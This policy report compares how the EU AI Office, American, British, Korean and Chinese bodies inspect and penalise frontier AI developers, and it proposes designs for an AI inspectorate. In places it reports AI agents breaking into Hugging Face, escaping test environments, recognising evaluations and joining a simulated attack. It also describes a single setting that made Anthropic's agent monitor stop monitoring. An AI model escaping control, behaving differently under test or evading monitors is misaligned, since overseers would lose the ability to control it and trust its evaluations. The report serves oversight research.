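Very few public bodies can both examine an advanced AI model and punish the company that made it. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, can do both. The American and British governments employ specialist testers who have no power to compel a company to do anything. The American officials who have that power mostly enforce laws written without AI in mind.

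| Body | Staff | Access to information | Penalties | Reported actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 in its evaluation unit (July 2026) | Can demand documents and access to models | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of a model | Information requests to more than 30 companies |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | General consumer protection and competition staff | Can subpoena documents and testimony | Usually only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
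| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Specialists inside a standards agency | By agreement with companies | None | Tests of models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | By agreement with companies | None | Tests of models |
| South Korea's science ministry | General ministry staff | Can demand records and inspect premises | Fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000 | Promised not to fine for at least the first year |
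| Cyberspace Administration of China | General internet regulator | Companies must register many services before launch | Can order services offline | Action against thousands of AI products |

### The AI Office's powers

Four articles of the AI Act give the Office its main powers over models. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for the technical documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

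Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A regulation of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets officials ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that run it, if the evaluation justifies it. They can have at least as much access as the company's own staff. They can also ask the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A developer that could see the evaluators' questions might be able to adjust a model to pass them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to meet emissions limits only when they detected a test.

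These articles don't let officials arrive at an AI company's office unannounced or question its staff on oath, although British mill inspectors could do both in 1833. The company also knows an evaluation is coming, because the decision ordering access sets a deadline for granting it. If the company doesn't substitute or alter the model, this warning matters less for testing it than for finding out whether engineers ignored an alarm six months ago.

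*Article 93* lets the Commission order a developer to meet certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A small evaluation unit therefore limits how often it can use this power. The article doesn't set the same condition for a recall, though the Commission would probably want an evaluation before taking such a drastic step.

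*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The same cap applies to breaking the rules, misleading the Commission, refusing an ordered measure and refusing access to a model. The British Act of 1833, by contrast, punished obstruction more lightly than a breach of its rules.

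Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings and can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of a breach. Such an order resembles the prohibition notice that the ILO recommends for imminent danger at work.

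### Staff and informants

Days before enforcement began, the unit using these powers had 36 people, according to Stan. That is about one person for each company that has received a request for information. Britain's first alkali inspectors each had far more sites, but a chemist could test chimney gas with a simple solution. A model evaluation needs several kinds of specialist, and the developer may release a new model soon afterwards. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it might be expected to favour a large number.

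The Office can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The evaluator METR has a contract to help the Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may be awkward to apply, because the most experienced evaluators tend to be those whom developers have already given access.

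People who suspect a breach can report it through three channels. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's developer. Insiders can use a whistleblower tool that the Commission launched in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who may use it.

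Of the EU AI Office's three complaint routes, only the whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Insiders have the most to lose from giving their names and are the most likely to know about a hidden incident. An anonymous tip led a British sub-inspector to the children hidden at the Earby mill. But a whistleblower reporting to the AI Office may have to explain which records to request, rather than which room to search, and the company may identify her by working out who had seen them.

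### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler was well placed to know, because his firm represents AI developers in the EU. Commission officials' statements to reporters fit this date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a spokesman on 26 August as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September,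 which must be too late.

The letters asked about safety, security, training and copyright. Companies whose models may pose systemic risks got extra questions about how they assess and reduce those risks. Each letter was headed "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

By October the Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the requests came after officials judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. About four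 months after OpenAI's disclosure, officials were still establishing basic facts or checking the answers they already had.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. This may be partly because its duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and these incidents happened during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. If a developer can test a dangerous model for months before the Act applies to it, the Office may get its strongest powers only after some of the harm has happened.

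The Commission's public statements have varied in tone. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an official who promised "constructive dialogue" with developers around the start of enforcement. In the same article, an association of small technology firms complained that Europe had responded to the first break-in with silence. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models.

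Up to late November, though, every reported step was a request for information. An open letter from three campaign groups, whose signatories included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. It pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for officials who could verify those declarations.

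Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Office is timid. Robert Angus Smith needed almost a year to report that every British alkali works met the acid limit, even though he had a numerical limit to check against. The Office's requests show that it will use its power to ask questions, but not whether it would penalise a large American company that answered badly.

### Who enforces the rest of the EU's rules

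The AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise many of the products built on them. For example, chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine. If a Danish travel agent builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and it fails to do this, the Danish authority normally enforces the rule. The AI Office enforces it when OpenAI runs the chatbot on its own model.

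Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this division could delay action against AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the travel agent's chatbot starts booking hotels nobody wanted, the fault could lie in the model, in the agent's instructions or in the combination of the two, so each authority could reasonably think the other should act first.

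National authorities also have a share of this work, and the Commission said in August that enforcement would depend on governments designating them and giving them enough resources. Gao reported that most member states were late in naming their contact points.

### The United States

The FTC has the strongest investigative powers of the American bodies that have acted so far. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. A subpoena for testimony lets officials question the people who made a decision, a power that the EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't provide.

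The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that its tests were safely isolated when it knew they weren't, that could be deceptive. If the company promised nothing and its model broke into somebody else's computers, the case would be harder to make. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban. It has to obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. The American coal mine law of 1952 had the same weakness.

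The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, has specialists who can test a model, but it can't demand access or punish anyone. It doesn't need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It depends on agreements with developers to test the leading American models, which they keep on their own computers.

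Some states have rules for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger to life, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

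SB 53 gives California no right to test a model. Much of the attorney general's job under the law is to determine whether a company followed a plan it wrote itself. That is easier to check than a general duty to be safe, but a company can make compliance easy by promising little. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and a new office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027, so New York can't have enforced it yet.

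The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to obey the law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage a state from hiring people to enforce a law it might lose.

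Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent federal AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation would have to last 60 days to cost $15 million. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to fix a continuing fault quickly, but it is poorly suited to brief violations, such as a break-in that lasts an afternoon.

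### Britain, South Korea and China

The UK AI Security Institute probably has the most experienced government testers anywhere. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, almost three times as many as the EU's evaluation unit had a year later. Schwab and colleagues note that it tests what models can do, how well their safeguards hold up, and how much a model adds to what a user could already achieve. Hardly any other government document they examined calls for that last kind of test. But the institute has no statutory mandate. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a company change a model that does badly.

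South Korea's AI Framework Act, a binding law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks. The science ministry can inspect premises and order corrections, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act created no channel for reporting serious incidents. Financial regulators ask banks and other financial companies to report AI incidents, but that guidance is voluntary.

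In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register many public AI services with the Cyberspace Administration before launching them. Officials therefore know which services exist, which the European Office must find out by other means. The agency said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. Its rules mostly concern political and other forbidden content, so a large number of removals is poor evidence that the agency has reduced other dangers.

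### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. Schwab and colleagues examined 19 such countries and the EU itself, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills that had appeared by 30 July 2026 and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each country.

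The 101 documents contained 382 relevant provisions, but only 22% were in binding law. Tests were especially unlikely to be compulsory. Of the 136 provisions on testing and verification, six were in binding law, and only two of those, one European and one South Korean, required anything of the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required companies to assess themselves.

Bans often came without anyone to enforce them. More than half of the 127 prohibitions didn't say how anyone would detect a breach. Absolute bans were the least likely to do so, with 27 of 39 naming no method. Many of them were in criminal laws, which rely on ordinary policing, or in ethical charters, which rely on little more than reputation.

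The researchers counted nine dedicated AI regulators. Five of them, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes, had no enforcement powers. Governments set these five up to study and test models, so "regulator" is a loose term for them. The other four seem to be the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found.

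The 22% figure leaves out general laws on fraud, privacy or product safety unless they address the risks of general-purpose AI, so a country with few provisions may still be able to punish many AI harms. Longer laws can also count as more provisions. The researchers took their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look thorough. They read what the rules require but didn't measure whether anyone obeys them.

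### The case for voluntary access

Governments had practical reasons to start with voluntary testing. An institute can begin work without waiting years for a statute, and a company may show it an unreleased model that no law yet covers. Engineers may also speak more freely if their answers can't lead to a fine. For the same reason, India's national guidelines propose an incident database that people can report to without the threat of penalties.

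The British institute has achieved a good deal this way. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its own tests. The European Commission was still requesting this kind of evidence from companies in November. Compulsory powers would have added little without staff who knew how to run the institute's tests.

But voluntary access is least reliable when officials need it most, because a company that suspects its model will fail can delay the test or offer a few days instead of several weeks. Schwab and colleagues note that private evaluators already complain of inconsistent access and very short deadlines. A government tester also needs the company's goodwill to see the next model, which creates a little of the pressure that made Gujarat's auditors so lenient. Federal officials likewise needed American mine owners' goodwill until they gained a right of entry in 1941.

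The British institute's results are therefore good evidence that its staff are skilled, but much weaker evidence that companies would cooperate if its findings threatened a major product. Canada's voluntary code of conduct has been less successful. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carries little weight because major frontier developers haven't signed it.

### The case for existing regulators

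A government could instead give the work to regulators that already have powers. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, 31 were created for AI, and only four of those had enforcement powers, compared with about 65 (58%) of the other 113. A banking supervisor already knows which firms it oversees, employs people who visit them and can punish those that ignore it. Banks may follow even its informal advice, since they expect to discuss it at the next inspection.

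Existing regulators can also move quickly, as Italy's data protection authority did with Replika. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. An expert there reported that industry resisted at first, but that chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves. As a buyer, Japan's government requires suppliers of generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update.

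But these regulators mostly oversee the companies that use AI, and seldom the company that trained the model. If the same fault appears in a bank's chatbot, a hospital's records system and a school's tutoring app, three regulators may each see one small problem. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining reports across different developers' models. Older reporting rules may also miss an AI incident completely. A bank might have to report a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment, but it might not have to report an AI agent that escaped its controls without causing any of these.

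## Designing an AI inspectorate from this evidence

The older evidence applies to AI only where the same problems lead firms to break rules and inspectors to miss the violations. Several of those problems clearly exist in AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, just as Bryant and May knew more about its sick workers. Developers also compete closely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. A company that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Expertise is also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialist bodies that evaluate frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full time.

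Other features of AI have no close parallel in the mills. A few companies train the leading models and countless people use them, so an inspectorate could know every developer well but could not inspect every use. A boiler stayed much the same between yearly tests unless someone repaired it, whereas a developer can change a model for all its users overnight. Many developers are abroad, and international inspection has been slow to emerge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model arrangement for inspections, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

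Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a boiler. Some models can apparently recognise when they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites research on OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. The paper also describes an experimental Anthropic model that readily joined a simulated attack on Hugging Face, although the company's automated tests had found no severe problem with it.

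The comparison can be useful despite these differences. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and argues that a difference can be informative when it shows why a policy won't transfer. For example, yearly tests suited boilers because boilers changed slowly, which is a good reason not to rely on yearly tests for AI models. But Hatz also warns that we can't rerun history for comparison and that the surviving record may be biased.

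Historians mostly study inspectorates that lasted, because those left decades of reports, and this bias probably makes inspection look better than it was. Suppose that 8 of 20 inspectorates worked, and that 7 of those 8 left good archives but only 2 of the 12 failures did. A historian relying on those archives would find that 78% had worked, when the true figure was 40%. We know about the mill visitors of 1802 and the steamboat inspectors of 1838 largely because better systems replaced them and people wanted to explain why. A failed inspectorate that nobody replaced would be much harder to find.

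### When Britain acted too early

Most of the cases so far involve late rules. Britain's Locomotive Acts are the best-known example of regulating too early. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, and someone had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had reason to worry, since steam engines weighing up to 14 tons frightened horses and had already killed people. But railway companies and the horse-carriage trade also wanted strict limits on a competitor, as Stigler's theory predicts.

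By the 1890s the same law applied to cars weighing about a ton. Parliament didn't raise the speed limit to 14 miles an hour until 1896, and critics have said that Britain lost an early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States because of the delay. They probably overstate the damage. Practical petrol cars appeared only in the mid-1880s, so the law can have held them back for only about ten of its thirty-one years. Germany also had the engineers who built the first ones.

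Still, the harm from a rule like this is easy to overlook, because nobody can count the cars that people never built. The Acts also gave inventors no way to show that a lighter vehicle with better brakes deserved different treatment. The American pressure test of 1852 left room for new designs, since any boiler strong enough could pass. These examples favour first requiring companies to test models and disclose the results, because those requirements are easier to relax than limits on what people may build. They are a weaker argument for delaying regulation, because officials who can't see inside a company won't learn much in the meantime.

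### Getting inside the company

British mill inspectors could enter without permission, and American mine inspectors achieved little while they could only make requests. The "embedded assessment" that Charnock and colleagues describe is the current proposal closest to a right of entry. Independent evaluators would work in a developer's offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors.

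Two trials suggest what such access can achieve. In March 2026 one evaluator from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity and stop monitoring it, a flaw that METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to spot. The second trial followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

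The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, but a company can withdraw a promise when the findings become embarrassing. *The Law of Stop* (2026) therefore calls for enforceable rights for outside evaluators to inspect models and test procedures, contest findings, and get answers from the regulator.

One serious objection from developers is that evaluators might leak trade secrets or the model itself. Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators would use company laptops on site, which is safer than sending credentials over the internet, and could agree not to join a competitor for a time. Bank and nuclear inspectors already work under similar restrictions.

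A company might also offer evaluators something else, such as more queries, in place of deep access. Goyal and colleagues tested such trade-offs by training small neural networks as auditors and varying each auditor's size, its number of queries and how much of a model's inner workings it could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped most in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the inner workings was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. In detecting lies by four large language models, some internal access was crucial, but deeper access added little. Two of the three tasks used small models built for the study, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that an inspectorate needs the deepest access when it suspects the company of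 cheating.

Surprise visits address the same suspicion. EU law already lets national product-safety authorities inspect business premises unannounced, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, and lawmakers could explicitly extend that power to cover model developers. Surprise inspections of data centres are feasible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer might need time to arrange security or pause a training run, and that surprise adds little when the evidence is hard to alter.

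Zou's study of air monitors and the Volkswagen case are good evidence that firms behave differently when they know the test date. With AI, evaluators may need to surprise the model as well as the company, because the model may recognise a test. They could examine a random sample of records from ordinary use, when the model was not being tested. They could also choose at random which releases to examine closely, so that researchers could compare those releases with the rest, even though there are too few companies for a trial like OSHA's.

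### How many evaluators

The number of staff an inspectorate needs depends mainly on how many models it examines and how thoroughly. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year that need evaluation, and five specialists spend six weeks on each model. That is 150 staff-days a model and 6,000 a year. If each evaluator can spend 150 days a year on this work, with the rest going to training, reports and legal cases, the inspectorate needs 40 evaluators.

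| Plan | Staff-days a year | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person for three weeks on each of 40 models | 600 | 4 |
| Five people for six weeks on each of 40 models | 6,000 | 40 |
| The same, but developers release a major update every month | 18,000 | 120 |
| Ten people for twelve weeks on each of 40 models | 24,000 | 160 |
| Ten people for twelve weeks on the 10 riskiest models, and one person for three weeks on each of the others | 6,450 | 43 |

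The AI Office's evaluation unit, with 36 people in July 2026, could almost carry out the second plan if it did nothing else. The last plan needs only slightly more people and concentrates on the models most likely to be dangerous. The Gujarat regulator got more from its visits by targeting them in a similar way. The plan would work badly if officials chose the wrong ten models. American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and doing the same at ten AI developers would take at least 20 more people.

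Timing limits these plans as much as staff numbers do. If a developer replaces a model every three months, a twelve-week evaluation that starts on release day ends when the model is about to be replaced. Evaluators would have to start before release, which is another reason to have people inside the company. AI tools could speed up the work, but at OpenAI the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

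The cost of staff is small compared with the industry's revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate, a 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue alone would raise $68 million a year, enough to spend $425,000 on each of 160 evaluators. But recruiting 160 people from a field of a few hundred would leave many of the organisations that now do this work without evaluators, so an inspectorate would also have to train people.

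Higher pay would help an AI inspectorate compete with developers for staff, but governments may be unwilling to pay evaluators several times what they pay other officials. A report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns that funding a regulator through a levy could give companies more influence over it, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The steamboat law of 1852 reduced that danger by sending owners' fees to the Treasury, and a levy that companies can't withhold or negotiate would do much the same. Banning inspectors from moving straight to a regulated company would also protect independence, but it would make the job less attractive to the people the inspectorate most needs.

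Low pay drove good inspectors out of some steamboat districts, and Britain's alkali inspectors succeeded partly because they were chemists. But neither case shows how much more a government should pay for expertise when private employers can outbid it.

### Who chooses the auditor

Private auditors could do some of the work. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. If the developer can choose and replace the auditor, these audits have the same weakness as Gujarat's before the reform. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. They think the evidence is too thin to recommend one, but they do recommend an "auditor of auditors", a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that supervises American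 accounting firms.

The Gujarat reform is the best available model, but it would need changes for AI. Random assignment worked there because many audit firms could measure smoke. In AI, one auditor may specialise in testing models for deception and another in testing whether they could help someone build biological weapons, so a random choice could send an auditor without the right expertise. An official could instead choose at random from the auditors qualified in each subject, though some subjects may have only one.

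Checking the auditors would also be harder. If an engineer measured twice as much dust in a chimney as the auditor had reported, the auditor had probably cheated. But two honest evaluators can get different results from the same AI model because they phrased a question differently, or because the developer updated the model between their tests. The regulator could require every auditor to run a few fixed tests on a saved copy of the model, and could then repeat a random fifth of those tests itself. Rewarding auditors for agreeing on open-ended judgments would be unwise, because they might stop reporting unusual findings.

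### Getting companies to report incidents

Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. A broader reporting duty would cover near misses, such as an AI agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats how broad mandatory reporting should be as unsettled, and warns that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk. The inspectorate would also need staff to analyse the reports. If ten developers each reported 50 near misses a year and each report took two days to analyse, it would need about seven more people.

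The larger difficulty is that a company may be penalised for reporting honestly. Suppose a breach carries a €10 million fine, and a company that hides it has a 10% chance of being caught. A company that cares only about money will report the breach only if the total fine for hiding it exceeds €100 million. If prompt reporting cuts the fine to €1 million, the total fine for hiding the breach need only exceed €10 million.

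*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a confidential system for reporting aviation incidents that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to improve the EU's AI incident reporting in a similar way, by separating reports from liability and using independent investigators.

This protection could let companies escape punishment by confessing, so lawmakers could limit it to prompt, complete reports and exclude deliberate breaches. Victims could keep their right to sue, but companies that feared lawsuits would then have less reason to be frank. Aviation is also an imperfect model for AI because pilots often report mistakes to protect other pilots, while a developer's report may reveal its weaknesses to competitors.

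Purely voluntary reporting seems too weak. About 90% of harmful drug reactions in Britain go unreported, according to Gilbert + Tobin's summary. A legal duty to report can also fail if nobody checks the records behind the reports, as Bryant and May's hidden cases show. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what an agent did, documents about the system and information on the tools it used, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. An inspector could then compare a random sample of logs with the incidents the company had reported.

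### A fine worth less than a day's revenue

The EU AI Act caps most fines on model developers at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For a company with steady revenue, that is about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365). For a growing company, the cap equals fewer days of current revenue, because last year's turnover was lower.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported revenue of $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it grew steadily between those dates, the 2025 total was about $5.2 billion, so the maximum fine in late 2026 would be about $156 million. At the third quarter's rate of $185 million a day, Anthropic earns that in about 20 hours.

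The table applies the same cap to four cases, all with revenue of $17 billion in the latest third quarter. The second case uses OpenAI's revenue growth rate from the first quarter of 2026 ($5.7 billion) to the second ($6.7 billion).

| Case | Preceding year's turnover | Maximum fine | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $68 billion | $2.0 billion | 11 |
| Growth of 17.5% a quarter | $33 billion | $1.0 billion | 5.4 |
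| Anthropic, fined in late 2026 | $5.2 billion | $156 million | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, fined in 2027 | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 8.2 |

The last row assumes that fourth-quarter revenue equals third-quarter revenue, and that "the preceding year" means the year before the decision, as it normally does in EU competition cases. If both assumptions hold, the Commission could raise the maximum fine almost tenfold by waiting until January to decide.

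The fine also has to be compared with what a company gains from the breach. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or $18.5 million a day, and half of that would go to computing costs. Skipping a six-week evaluation would then be worth about $388 million, two and a half times the maximum fine in late 2026. If the company thought it had a 25% chance of being caught and fined that maximum, the expected penalty would be $39 million, or about four days of the gain. Even at the 2027 maximum, the expected penalty would be $377 million, slightly less than the gain.

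These percentages are invented, and a real company would have other reasons to test. OpenAI, for example, said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But an early release could be worth more than six weeks of sales if the customers it attracts stay for years. Lawmakers could base the cap on the latest twelve months' revenue, or let the regulator impose a fine and also take away the gain from the breach.

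Recall orders may deter developers more than fines do. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU and one model earned half of that, withdrawing the model there would cost the company $18.5 million a day in sales. After nine days, the loss would exceed the maximum fine in late 2026. But the company would know that officials might hesitate to order a recall, because it would also disrupt hospitals and businesses that relied on the model.

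An inspectorate therefore needs a penalty between a fine and a recall, such as forbidding a developer to release its next model until evaluators confirm that the last fault is fixed. The delay would cost the company money every day without taking anything away from existing users. Repeated breaches could bring longer waits and higher fines, as in the American system for air polluters. Escalation needs frequent inspection, which is much easier with ten developers than with millions of workplaces. Escalation should not apply to the most dangerous breaches, because a warning after the first offence could come too late.

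### Publishing the findings

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would disclose whether the removed material affected their conclusions. Japan's 2025 AI law relies more heavily on publicity. It uses guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties on private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

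A detailed report could help an attacker exploit a weakness before the company fixes it, so publication may have to wait. Media criticism after an incident may also lead developers to hide the next one, or evaluators to soften their conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues note. An inspectorate could publish its own findings and sanctions in full while keeping voluntary near-miss reports anonymous. But there are so few developers that outsiders might easily guess which one had sent a report.

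OSHA's press releases improved compliance mostly at other firms nearby. AI has few developers, and they already follow each other's troubles closely, so they would learn little from a press release. Publicity might have more effect on the thousands of companies that build products on their models, because a small firm may never have heard of a sanction against a similar firm, but nobody has yet tested this.

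### Rules that can change

AI rules need a way to change without a new statute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that that much computing would fall in cost from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. The bill would then have stopped covering equally powerful models because they cost less than $100 million to train. The Locomotive Acts had the opposite fault and kept covering vehicles that had become less dangerous.

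Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the Ada Lovelace report recommends copying climate law, so that Parliament would set broad goals and a regulator would adjust the specific targets as evidence came in. Brundage and colleagues also want any legal definition of frontier AI to be easy to revise, partly because developers now get better results by using more computing power when a model runs, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. The history of the Evans safety guard supports this approach, since steamboat inspectors spent years asking Congress to amend technical clauses that they could have corrected themselves if the law had let them.

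A regulator with the flexibility to tighten a threshold can also loosen it under pressure from industry, and companies can't plan around a rule that changes every few months. It would help if the regulator published the evidence for each change and gave notice, except in emergencies. The tests and thresholds could change while the duties to allow access, keep records and report incidents stayed fixed.

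Some writers would go further and let AI laws expire unless lawmakers renew them, as Marchant suggested. Expiry forces a review, but it also lets opponents end a rule by blocking its replacement. America's coal mine standards of 1947 expired without a replacement. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it, and to set a legal deadline for the review. OSHA has worked faster under outside timetables, which suggests that such deadlines can help.

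The reviews would have to be frequent. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a threshold that officials reviewed only every two years could be badly out of date for most of that period. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, suggests that governments can use the expectation of regulation to get companies to build their own capacity. Postponing whole laws, unlike updating thresholds, could weaken that effect, because companies have less reason to hire and train people for a rule if they expect its starting date to move again.
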